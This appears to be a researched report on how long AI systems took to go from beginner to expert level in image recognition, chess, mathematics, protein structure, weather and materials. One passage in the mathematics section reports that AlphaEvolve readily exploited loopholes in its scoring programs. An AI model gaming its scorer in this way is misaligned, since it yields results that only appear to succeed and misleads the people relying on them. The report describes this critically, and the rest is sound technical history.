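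The annotators had practised on a few hundred images, which makes them more like trained beginners than specialists, so the three years may end near the bottom of the human range. Few people practise sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, so nobody knows how well a human champion would do. The 5.1% is also imprecise because it rests on 1,500 images. Chance alone could move it by about one percentage point either way, and the winning 4.5% lies within that margin.

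A stronger human benchmark, however, would probably not lengthen the three years to decades. Many human errors came from confusing similar things, such as breeds of dog, or from forgetting that a category existed, and specialists with more practice could avoid a lot of these. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* dates the first program with half the human error rate to 2017, so if specialists halved the annotator's error rate, the three years would become about five. At lower error rates the test becomes unreliable, because about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong.

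### Twenty years just below the specialists

*Sensitivity* is the share of diseased eyes that a screening program for diabetic retinopathy catches, and *specificity* is the share of healthy eyes it correctly clears. In *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, Johnson averaged the results of 14 eye specialists, judged against the pooled opinion of several experts, and found a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 95%.

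A 1996 program for detecting eye disease had 88.4% sensitivity and 83.5% specificity. It caught more disease than the average specialist, but it raised false alarms on about 16 of every hundred healthy eyes, compared with the specialist's five. Over the next twenty years, other programs improved one figure at the expense of the other. One in 2013 reached 97% sensitivity but only 59% specificity. In late 2016, a Google program reached 97.5% sensitivity and 93.4% specificity, performing about as well as the eight specialists Google compared it with. Johnson says this progress took about ten years, but the 1996 and 2016 results are twenty years apart. They also cover only the upper part of the range of human skill, since nobody recorded when a program matched a beginner.

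### What AlphaZero did in nine hours

AlphaZero is the best evidence that expertise can come quickly. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess. It played random moves at first, but after four hours of training it overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program that people had refined for years. With the same method, it overtook the leading program for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in under two hours. In Go, it took eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

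The method is self-play. At its centre is a neural network that takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each possible move (p), and an estimate of the final result (v), from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's settings start out random, so both are worthless at first. Training then goes round a loop:

1. Before each move, the program tries out 800 continuations from the current position. It favours moves that the network rates highly, that have led to promising positions, or that it has rarely tried.
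2. It counts how often it tried each move and turns the counts into a new set of probabilities (π). These are usually better than the network's first guess, because they take account of what happens a few moves later.
3. The program plays both sides in this way until the game ends. The rules then give the true result (z), which is a win, a loss or a draw.
4. A training procedure adjusts the network so that v moves towards z, and p moves towards π.
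5. The adjusted network plays the next games.

The adjustment in step 4 makes this quantity as small as possible:

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the network misjudged who would win. The second is large when it gave a low probability to moves that the search rated highly. The third discourages extreme values in the network's settings (θ), and c controls how strongly. The search improves on the network's guess by looking ahead, the network learns to make the improved guess without searching, and the next search starts from there. The opponent is always as strong as the learner, so the games never become too easy or too hard.

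All this depends on exact rules, so that the search can compute the position after each move, and a clear result, so that the program can determine when a game is over and who won. If the rules were slightly wrong, the network would learn to excel at a slightly different game. DeepMind later built MuZero, which learned to predict the consequences of its moves without having the rules built in, but it still trained in a simulator that applied them and scored each game correctly.

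AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in its full nine hours of training, which would take a person playing ten games a day about 12,000 years. It used 5,000 specialised chips for this, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to do the first four hours' work. In the match that followed, AlphaZero won 28 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Stockfish's developers objected to the match conditions, but AlphaZero also won a later 1,000-game match under more usual conditions.

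These hours are training time, so they don't shorten the 49 years, though *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?*, a discussion of the same question, suggests that the leap may be more relevant to forecasts. AlphaZero shows that, with the right method and enough chips, a machine can go through the whole human range in chess within hours.

### Why the crossings took so long

One explanation is that people built the early programs by hand. A traditional chess program scores a position using features that experts thought of, such as king safety or pawn structure, and its makers tune the weight of each. Progress then depends on someone having the next idea. This approach was especially hard to apply to Go. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that Go programs were stuck around strong amateur level for years, and that experts thought they were at least a decade from playing like a grandmaster.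 In 2006, a new search method based on random sampling brought a big gain. AlphaGo's developers later combined it with neural networks and reinforcement learning, and champions were losing to the program within about a year. Progress in Go was therefore uneven over the thirty years, and fast at the end.

Silver and colleagues list several chess programs that used learning before AlphaZero did in 2017. NeuroChess, from 1995, won only 13% of its games against an ordinary chess program. KnightCap later reached the level of a human master, and Giraffe, which trained by self-play, played about as well as an international master in 2015. Even if we count only programs that learned, it took more than twenty years to get from NeuroChess to AlphaZero.

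Hardware is part of the reason. Games researchers long thought neural networks too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and Plaat says that this changed in 2013, when graphics chips made it possible to train a network to play Atari video games. Better methods and better chips arrived together, so we can't tell from the dates how much each contributed. But deep neural networks completed the Go, StarCraft, retinopathy and ImageNet crossings, all between 2015 and 2018, which suggests that much of the delay was a wait for that one invention. Researchers who take up a new task today already have it, so there is good reason to expect shorter crossings than in the past.

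The other possibility is that the last steps to the top really are harder. Chess shows little sign of this within the human range. The best program was rated 3558 in 2020, so programs gained about 47 points a year after passing the best human, slightly more than before. But chips improved exponentially throughout, so each extra point may have needed more computing power than the last.

AlphaZero's progress did slow down. It drew level with Stockfish after four hours of training, and after five more it led by only about 100 rating points, based on its 64% score in their match. Draws are common in top-level chess and narrow rating gaps, which may explain some of the slowdown. But the slowdown came at a rating of around 3500, some 600 points above Carlsen, so if chess has a ceiling, it is far above the best human.

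### Which tasks make it into the sample

AI Impacts could measure how long machines took to cross the human range only where they had finished or nearly finished, which leaves out the slowest cases. Its researchers thought robots were still at the low end of the human range at handling objects, and they quoted roboticist Aaron Dollar's estimate that robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level in twenty years. Robots could turn out to take longer to cross the range in handling objects than machines took in chess, but no average includes them because they haven't finished.

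Very fast crossings from beginner to champion may be missing too. If a machine goes from useless to superhuman in one step, as calculators more or less did in arithmetic, there may be no record of it as a beginner. Many developers also test their programs only against experts, so it is hard to tell when those programs reached beginner level.

The age of a task also limits how long a crossing the table can show. Chess programs had been around since the 1950s, but the ImageNet contest began in 2010, so a study from 2020 couldn't have found an ImageNet crossing longer than ten years. Recent tasks can appear in the table only if their crossings were short, so the drop from 49 years to three isn't enough to establish a trend.

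### From games to science

Chess, one of three board games among the six cases, met the conditions for fast learning from the start because it has exact rules, clear results and quick games. Machines still took half a century to go from beginner to champion, because nobody had a method that could make full use of these advantages. A good verifier is therefore not enough to make a field quick to master. How quickly machines will master a scientific task with a good verifier depends on whether today's learning methods are already good enough, as they were for AlphaZero, or new ones must be invented.

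The gap between beginners and experts is probably wide in science, as it is in chess, because people in both fields spend decades learning from the best of their predecessors. The gap on ImageNet was small partly because nobody had made a career of it. A machine may quickly overtake people at a task they have barely practised, such as labelling thousands of cell images, but take much longer at one they have worked on all their lives.

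Screening for eye disease is the closest of the six to scientific work, since the pictures come from nature and experts disagree about the answers. It also shows how widely programs can vary even after a machine has matched the experts in a published test. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven programs on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. The best caught 86% of the disease and the worst 51%, and most did no better than human graders.

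## How fast did AI go from contest problems to research in mathematics?

Machines took about half a century to go from beginner to champion at chess, but only about five years to go from school arithmetic to famous open problems in mathematics. This makes mathematics the strongest recent case for the claim that expertise follows quickly once a machine is competent. Lack of human practice might explain fast progress on ImageNet, but it can't explain the speed in mathematics, because people have worked at mathematics for thousands of years and many spend their careers on it.

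| Date | Problems | Best result | Who judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2021 | School arithmetic | 55%, when children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% | OpenAI |
| 2023 | Maths section of the SAT | 700 out of 800 | OpenAI |
| July 2024 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 28 points out of 42 (silver level) | Two mathematicians Google DeepMind chose |
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | 35 points out of 42 (gold level) | Contest officials for Google DeepMind, former medallists for OpenAI |
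| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | A claimed proof | Lean (a proof checker) and some mathematicians |
| October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | 372 claimed results | Lean, for fewer than half |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | A proof, with a human guide | Lean and several other proof checkers |

### From school problems to the Olympiad

The early figures come from Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*. OpenAI's researchers were delighted with the 55% score, because models of the time were poor at reasoning step by step. Two years later the company's top model did the same test easily, but many teenagers could still beat its score on the SAT, an American college entrance exam.

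The Olympiad is a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Contestants have nine hours over two days to solve six problems, each worth seven points, and must write full proofs. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four problems and finished one point short of gold. The comparison favors the AI systems, because people translated the problems into a formal language for them and some solutions took up to three days.

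In 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the students' time limit, reading and writing ordinary language. Contest officials marked Google DeepMind's proofs. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's, and the company announced the score itself. The organisers said they couldn't check how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had helped. Both systems scored exactly the minimum for gold, behind five students who got full marks.

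### Searching for a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A small part of it, the kernel, checks that each step follows from basic axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* stresses how different this is from a language model, which is statistical and can be fluently wrong. Lean is therefore close to an ideal verifier, and AlphaProof used it in a loop much like AlphaZero's:

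1. Someone writes the problem in Lean as a statement to prove.
2. A neural network suggests possible next steps, such as applying a known theorem or splitting the problem into cases.
3. Lean rejects the invalid steps. For each valid one, it shows what remains to be proved.
4. The search continues from the most promising positions until nothing remains to be proved.
5. Training makes the steps in successful proofs more likely, so the next search starts from better suggestions.

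A theorem prover, unlike a program that learns by self-play, needs a supply of problems it can sometimes solve. AlphaProof's developers used a language model to turn about a million written problems into roughly 80 million Lean statements. When AlphaProof could not solve a hard Olympiad problem, it generated easier variations and trained on those first. This gave it the gradually harder problems that fast learning seems to need.

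Most mathematics isn't written in Lean, so for years the checker was of little use for research. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes how quickly AI systems learned to translate ordinary proofs into Lean. In May 2026, Meta published a paper claiming to have translated 26 textbooks, but it was full of errors. In early September, a group of Anthropic's AI agents translated a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines of code that experts accepted. By 9 November, Anthropic could do it in 30 hours.

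Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, one of the leading experts on Lean, had been working on his own translation. After Anthropic announced the result, he discussed it in Xena's *FLT* (2026) and conceded in the title that the company had beaten him to it. The two systems came from different companies, so the four months between them don't precisely measure how long the advance took. Still, AI took months rather than decades to go from producing unusable work to completing a task that had occupied a leading expert. The advance also gave machines a way to check their own research.

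### Searching for a program

Some problems ask for an object rather than a proof, such as the largest set of points that obeys some rule. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2023, looks for a short program that builds the object:

1. A person writes a scoring program and a simple first attempt.
2. The system shows a language model some of the best programs so far.
3. The model writes a new one.
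4. The computer runs it, scores the object it builds and discards programs that fail.
5. Good programs join the collection, and the loop starts again.

FunSearch had one of its successes on the cap set problem, which asks how many points we can choose from a grid without any three lying on a line. Each coordinate has three possible values, and lines can wrap around the edges. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512.

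In 2025, AlphaEvolve extended the method to much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best general method until then, known since 1969, needed 49.

Program search can make progress long before it has a good answer, because a score gives partial credit, whereas a proof is either complete or not. But finding a set of 512 points doesn't prove that 513 is impossible, and the language model doesn't learn during the search; only the collection of programs improves. The scoring program must also have no loopholes. When Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics), and three colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025, they found it very good at exploiting loopholes.

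### Two tests that seem to disagree

FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Mathematicians wrote the hardest part, Tier 4, to resemble research, but each problem has a known answer that a computer can check. The best score was about 5% in July 2025, 48% in May 2026 and 97.6% in September 2026. Some of the last rise may come from corrections to the problem set, because a correct answer gets no credit when the answer key has an error.

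Epoch's FrontierMath Erdős consists of 68 open problems associated with Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician famous for posing such problems. A system gets a fixed budget for each problem. In the official run, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, or about 3%.

In the same year, AI solved nearly all of the Tier 4 problems but only 3% of the Erdős set. But somebody already knew the answer to each Tier 4 problem, so people could collectively get a perfect score. Nobody was known to have solved any of the Erdős problems when Epoch chose them, so the human score was zero. A machine that scores 3% may already be better at these problems than any one mathematician, or it may have been lucky with two that few people had tried. We can't tell without giving experts the same problems and a comparable budget.

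The success rate also depends on the budget and the choice of problems, so no single percentage measures how much of open mathematics these systems can solve. With a proof checker, more attempts usually produce more solutions. OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to an unreleased model and published 372 results, or 9%, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that an earlier company announcement implied a success rate of 45%.

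### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the answer to each of seven questions. One was whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that it can.

IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours on the related Euler equations. About 10,000 agents then worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean. The 88-hour run totaled about 880,000 hours of work, which would have taken a single agent about a century.

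OpenAI began this work after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had solved a related problem. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denied, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026). If the allegations are true, the 88-hour figure excludes some of the human work behind the proof.

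Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the proof but struggled to learn anything from its 166 pages. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team then found that the paper and the Lean code don't match. In one place, the paper has a four where the code has a five, and the paper's version makes the stronger claim. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen said the code probably does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models may have found two different proofs, so the paper still needs to be checked separately.

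### How much of the October release is checked

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, which it grouped into 372 results. It claimed full solutions for 63% of these and special cases for another 27%. One manuscript claims that however you colour the plane with five colours, two points exactly one unit apart will share a colour. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model did more than search for objects that break a rule.

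Leech and colleagues say 42% of results have a complete Lean proof, while Quanta Magazine says about a third. Even the lower figure may mislead readers who assume that Lean has checked each paper's main theorem. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

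Translating a statement correctly into Lean can be harder than it looks. By Fermat's Last Theorem, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would never accept a proof of that false version, but it would accept a proof of a true statement that is weaker than the one in the paper.

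Something similar happened with another of the seven prize problems, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. OpenAI claimed to have solved part of it and gave its proof to five physicists. Their paper, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), reports that the formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to establish the claim. The physicists devised stronger tests, which the proof passed.

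The October results that were not formalised depend on human readers to check them, and readers began finding errors within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October over a sign error and revised 14 others. None of the three had Lean code. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who had been excited about one of them, told Brumfiel (2026), in *AI is shaking up the field of mathematics. But what comes next?*, that the error was subtle but invalidated the whole paper. Dana Moshkovitz of the University of Texas at Austin had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in computer science. She thought the new proof looked right, though the write-up was terrible.

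Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Only three of the 722 have been withdrawn, but that reflects only the errors people have found, and few people have had time to read hundreds of badly written papers.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says that every zero of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood ones, has a real part of exactly ½. These zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. In August, Claude failed to prove the hypothesis but made progress on a related problem, according to Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. In October, OpenAI claimed in one of its manuscripts that no zero has a real part above ⅞. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis that he had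 found with Claude.

The new proof came as 17 million lines of Lean and no conventional paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains how volunteers checked it in a day, using four tests that Buzzard had set out the week before:

- Is the statement right? Experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library.
- Does the code run? Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
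- Does it prove that statement and not an easier one? Two independent tools confirmed that it does.
- Is the proof valid? Several independent checkers accepted it, in case Lean's own kernel had a bug.

This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for most of the October release. It establishes that the theorem is true, but not how much of the proof the machine produced. Alpöge says he guided Claude to the right setting and that Claude then went beyond his expertise. Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

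According to the same report, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an incomplete proof by a completely different route on the day of Alpöge's announcement. He had worked on it for almost 12 years without using AI. His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, found it credible and without major gaps. If the proof holds up, the best human mathematicians could prove the Riemann hypothesis too, though one of them took far longer to do it.

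### One year or five?

Measuring the crossing time in research mathematics requires a date when machines were about as good as a new doctoral student. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed. By then, program search had improved some records, but general-purpose models had produced only isolated results on hard open questions.

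If AI reached the bottom of the range in late 2025, it took about a year from there to reach problems that had defeated the best human mathematicians. The time was a little over two years from the Olympiad silver medal of 2024, and about five from the school arithmetic of 2021. Even five years is a tenth of the time chess took, and it includes years when AI was below the level of any research student.

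These figures apply to proving theorems. A doctoral student also has to explain a proof so that others can use it, and the October manuscripts suggest the model did this badly. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them to him.

Mathematics also met all the conditions for fast learning. Answers are right or wrong, a computer can often check them in seconds, and models had already learned enough from human writing to succeed some of the time. Companies were spending heavily on it too, so we can't tell how long the move from contest problems to research would have taken with less money.

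### Whose problems, and whose ideas?

People chose the most famous problems, which was not an original choice. The Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis had been on the Clay Institute's list since 2000, and Martin Hairer, another Fields medallist, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next one solved.

It is less clear who posed the questions in the October release. Several mathematicians suspected that the model itself had come up with some of them, which were very specific or went against what experts believed, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked, and it published the prompts for only ten of its proofs. If the mathematicians are right, the model chose some of the problems as well as writing the proofs, but nobody outside the company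 can check.

Mathematicians also disagree about whether the proofs contain new concepts. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford says the October result on the zeta function combines many ideas that people had toyed with but lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to put together. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks ten Balabans would have finished the job by the 1990s, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. On this view, the machine mainly supplied an enormous amount of skilled labour.

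The Riemann proof may be different. Keating's first impression, after only a glance, was that its ideas were "completely different". But in The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, Tao says mathematicians have learned almost nothing from it, and compares the method to strip-mining.

Keating and Tao could both be right, because a proof can contain a new idea that nobody has found yet. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that people have already cut the Lean code from 17 million lines to 300,000 or fewer, and that some Fields medallists are starting to understand the argument. The essay's larger concern is where the next problems will come from. Mathematicians have tended to invent new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and a machine that settles the old ones in a few days may leave them fewer chances to do so.

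## What happened where AI learned to predict nature from data?

Predictions about a protein or a storm ultimately have to be tested against measurements, whereas software can check in seconds whether a mathematical argument is valid. People have been measuring nature for a long time, so researchers can train a machine on some of the records and test it on the rest. The results of this approach have varied a lot.

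| What the machine predicts | What it learns from | How researchers score it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shape of a protein | About 100,000 known structures and billions of sequences | Closeness to the measured shape, in a blind test | Two years from rough shapes to near-experimental accuracy |
| The weather, ten days ahead | About 40 years of global records | Error against what happened | About five years from first trials to beating the leading physics model |
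| Which crystals are stable | Calculations for tens of thousands of materials | Calculated energy, but nothing agreed for usefulness | Fast for stability, unclear for usefulness |
| How a cell reacts when a gene changes | Hundreds or thousands of altered genes | Several rival measures | Not there yet |

### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Reading the sequence is easy, but measuring the shape can take months or years. In 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* reported that 35% of human proteins had a measured structure, and many of those structures covered only part of the protein.

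In the early 1990s several groups claimed they could predict protein shapes from sequences. Some had probably tested their methods on proteins whose structure they already knew, according to Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*. To prevent this, John Moult of the University of Maryland and others set up a contest called CASP in 1994. Every two years, experimenters provide sequences whose structures aren't yet public. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the measured structures without knowing which team made each prediction.

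Since 1998 the main score has been GDT-TS. A computer lays the predicted chain over the measured one and works out what percentage of positions lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of where they should be (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). The score is the average:

GDT-TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

If 40% of positions are within 1 ångström, 70% within 2, 90% within 4 and all of them within 8, the score is 75. Very roughly, 20 means a random guess, 50 means the overall shape is right, and above 95 means the model is as accurate as one built from experimental data.

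For proteins with no known relatives, the first predictions were essentially random. Methods improved for a few years, but overall progress more or less stopped from 2002 to 2016. In 2018 the best scores on hard targets rose from around 40 to over 60, because several groups had started using deep learning. DeepMind's AlphaFold ranked first, though it had the best model for only about a third of targets. In 2020 its redesigned successor, AlphaFold 2, reached a median score of 92.4 across all targets. It usually scored above 80 even on the hardest ones, where the second-best models scored below 60.

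One assessor said that the AlphaFold 2 team was either close to solving the problem or cheating somehow. Lupas's group could check because they had X-ray data for a protein whose structure they had failed to solve for almost ten years, so nobody could have looked up the answer. They solved it easily using AlphaFold 2's prediction as a starting point.

### How AlphaFold uses a protein's relatives

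AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from evolutionary evidence rather than by simulating the forces that fold it. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so positions that change together across related species are probably close to each other. Researchers had this idea long before AlphaFold, but for years they couldn't separate direct contacts from indirect correlations.

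Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the method:

1. The program searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. It also looks for relatives whose structure people have already measured.
2. A neural network keeps one table for the aligned sequences and another for every pair of positions in the chain, and repeatedly uses each to update the other. It also pushes the pairs towards consistency. If A is near B and B is near C, for instance, A can't be far from C.
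3. A second network starts with all the amino acids piled up at one point and moves and rotates them into place.
4. The program feeds the result back in and goes round again.
5. It estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

The network trained on measured structures for about 11 days. The team also used an early version to predict the structures of some 350,000 more proteins, kept the high-confidence predictions, and trained a new network on those and the measured structures. This made the final network considerably more accurate. The 11 days don't include the decades of work and, by Lupas and colleagues' estimate, many billions of dollars of public money that produced the data.

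AlphaFold's accuracy drops a lot when it has fewer than about 30 sequences related to the protein whose structure it is predicting, though having more than 100 hardly helps. Jumper and colleagues think the network needs related sequences to find roughly the right shape, but can refine that shape without much help from the sequences.

### What it still predicts poorly

Predicting the structure of single proteins is nearly a solved problem. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that at least one group in the 2024 contest got the basic fold right for every target. Scores had barely risen since 2022, but *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to slight uncertainty in the experimental measurements. The predictions are now good enough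 that experimenters sometimes use them to correct their own structures.

The remaining errors reveal something about what the network has learned. Yuan and colleagues discuss a piece of a viral protein that experimenters had cut from a longer chain. The cut apparently made one end fold back on itself, but most programs predicted the shape it would have had in the whole protein. They had learned what natural proteins look like, and this piece doesn't occur in nature.

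Groups of proteins that bind together are harder to predict. Accuracy jumped in 2022, but half of the 2024 targets got only partially good predictions and over 30% proved highly difficult, according to *Practical Outcomes From CASP16 for Users in Need of Biomolecular Structure Prediction*. Antibodies, which are among the most useful proteins in medicine, are especially difficult, probably because an antibody and its target haven't evolved together and so carry no matching mutations.

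Predictions are worse still for RNA, a chemical relative of DNA that also folds into shapes. When there was no known structure to copy, almost all the 2024 predictions were poor, and deep learning did no better than older methods.

The organisers, CASP (2026), wrote that the 2024 results suggested "a performance plateau", and focused this year's contest on the weak spots. 毛 and 杨 (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, say a team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including antibody complexes. Its system runs several prediction programs in parallel and picks the best result. But a ranking shows only who won, so we can't tell from it whether antibodies have become much easier to predict.

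General-purpose models are catching up in protein design, a task related to predicting protein structure. OpenAI claims in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its latest models match or beat specialised programs on most of its protein tests, which include designing small proteins that attach to a given target. The company also admits that predicting a complete structure is still a clear weakness, so a general model has not yet replaced AlphaFold at the task it was built for.

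### Weather

The best weather forecasts used to come from physics alone. A supercomputer divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses equations for air flow, heat and moisture to calculate how each box will change. Learned models don't use these equations. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2023, predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current weather and the weather six hours ago. It then uses that prediction as the current weather and predicts the next six hours. A ten-day forecast takes 40 of these steps.

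GraphCast learned from 39 years of global weather data. Its developers compared it with the main physics model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which is generally considered the best in the world. GraphCast was more accurate on 90% of the 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time they tested, and it produced a forecast in under a minute on a single chip. Only five years earlier, researchers at ECMWF were testing neural networks on a grid with boxes over 600 km wide.

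Weather is a high-validity domain with unusually fast feedback, and forecasters had long agreed on how to score a forecast. Weather agencies adopted learned models quickly. ECMWF began running its own operationally alongside its physics model in February 2025, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. The American weather agency NOAA followed in December 2025. Its learned model uses 0.3% of the computing power of the physics version and predicts the tracks of tropical cyclones better, but the first version was worse at predicting their strength.

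The learned models still depend on physics models. Their training data come from a physics model that fills the gaps between past observations, and the operational systems start each forecast from an estimate of the atmosphere's state that a physics model helped to produce. The learned models may also do worse in conditions outside their training data. In 2025, Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics model was still better at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind. This is a serious weakness because these are the forecasts people most need to be right.

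### Materials

In 2023 Google DeepMind announced GNoME, a system for finding new stable crystals. A crystal is stable if its atoms can't lower their energy by rearranging into other compounds. GNoME proposes candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and a neural network estimates their energy. A slower quantum-mechanical calculation then checks the promising ones, and the results are added to the network's training data. Over several rounds, the share of candidates that passed the check rose from under 6% to over 80%.

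The final list had 381,000 new stable crystals, about eight times as many as people knew of before. Other researchers had independently made 736 of GNoME's structures, which supports the predictions but also means those 736 don't count as GNoME's discoveries.

Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful all at once. Many of the listed compounds were trivial variations on known ones, and others contained radioactive elements too scarce to be of much use. Chemists had similar doubts about a robotic laboratory that tried to make predicted compounds.

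GNoME's developers and its critics were largely measuring different things. The quantum calculation checks stability fairly well, and GNoME got better at predicting stability very quickly. But the calculation assumes a perfectly ordered crystal at absolute zero, and it doesn't show whether a chemist can make the compound or would want to. Usefulness has no comparable score, since it depends on whether someone needs a battery or a magnet. GNoME became an expert at stability, but it's hard to say how much that helped anyone find a better material.

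### Cell responses

Biologists can turn a gene up or down and measure how the activity of thousands of other genes changes. If a computer could predict the result, they could skip many of these experiments. In 2023, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* reported that GEARS, a deep-learning program, beat the alternatives it was tested against. Other groups then built "foundation models", large networks trained on data from millions of cells, and claimed that some could make these predictions too.

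In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested five foundation models and two other deep-learning models, one of which was GEARS. Their first dataset came from experiments that turned up 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes together. The researchers trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other half.

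As a comparison, the researchers used a formula that a student could apply by hand:

predicted effect of A and B together = effect of A + effect of B

The effects are on a logarithmic scale, so if A doubles the activity of some gene and B triples it, the formula predicts a sixfold rise. The formula uses no data on pairs, but all seven models had substantially larger errors than it did.

That might just mean genes rarely do anything surprising in combination, since only about 4% of the readings differed clearly from the formula's prediction. But those surprises are the main reason to want a clever model, and the models were no better at finding them than a rule that predicts no change at all. For genes that were not altered in the training data, no model consistently beat predicting the average of that data.

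Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues used only four datasets, all from cancer cells, but other groups found much the same. In *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) beat the best deep-learning models with a simple method at Pfizer. In *Systema*, simple averages did about as well as established models on ten datasets. The earlier successes may have come from comparisons with weak baselines. One foundation model, for instance, was compared with a linear model that seems to have been set up to predict no change for any unfamiliar gene.

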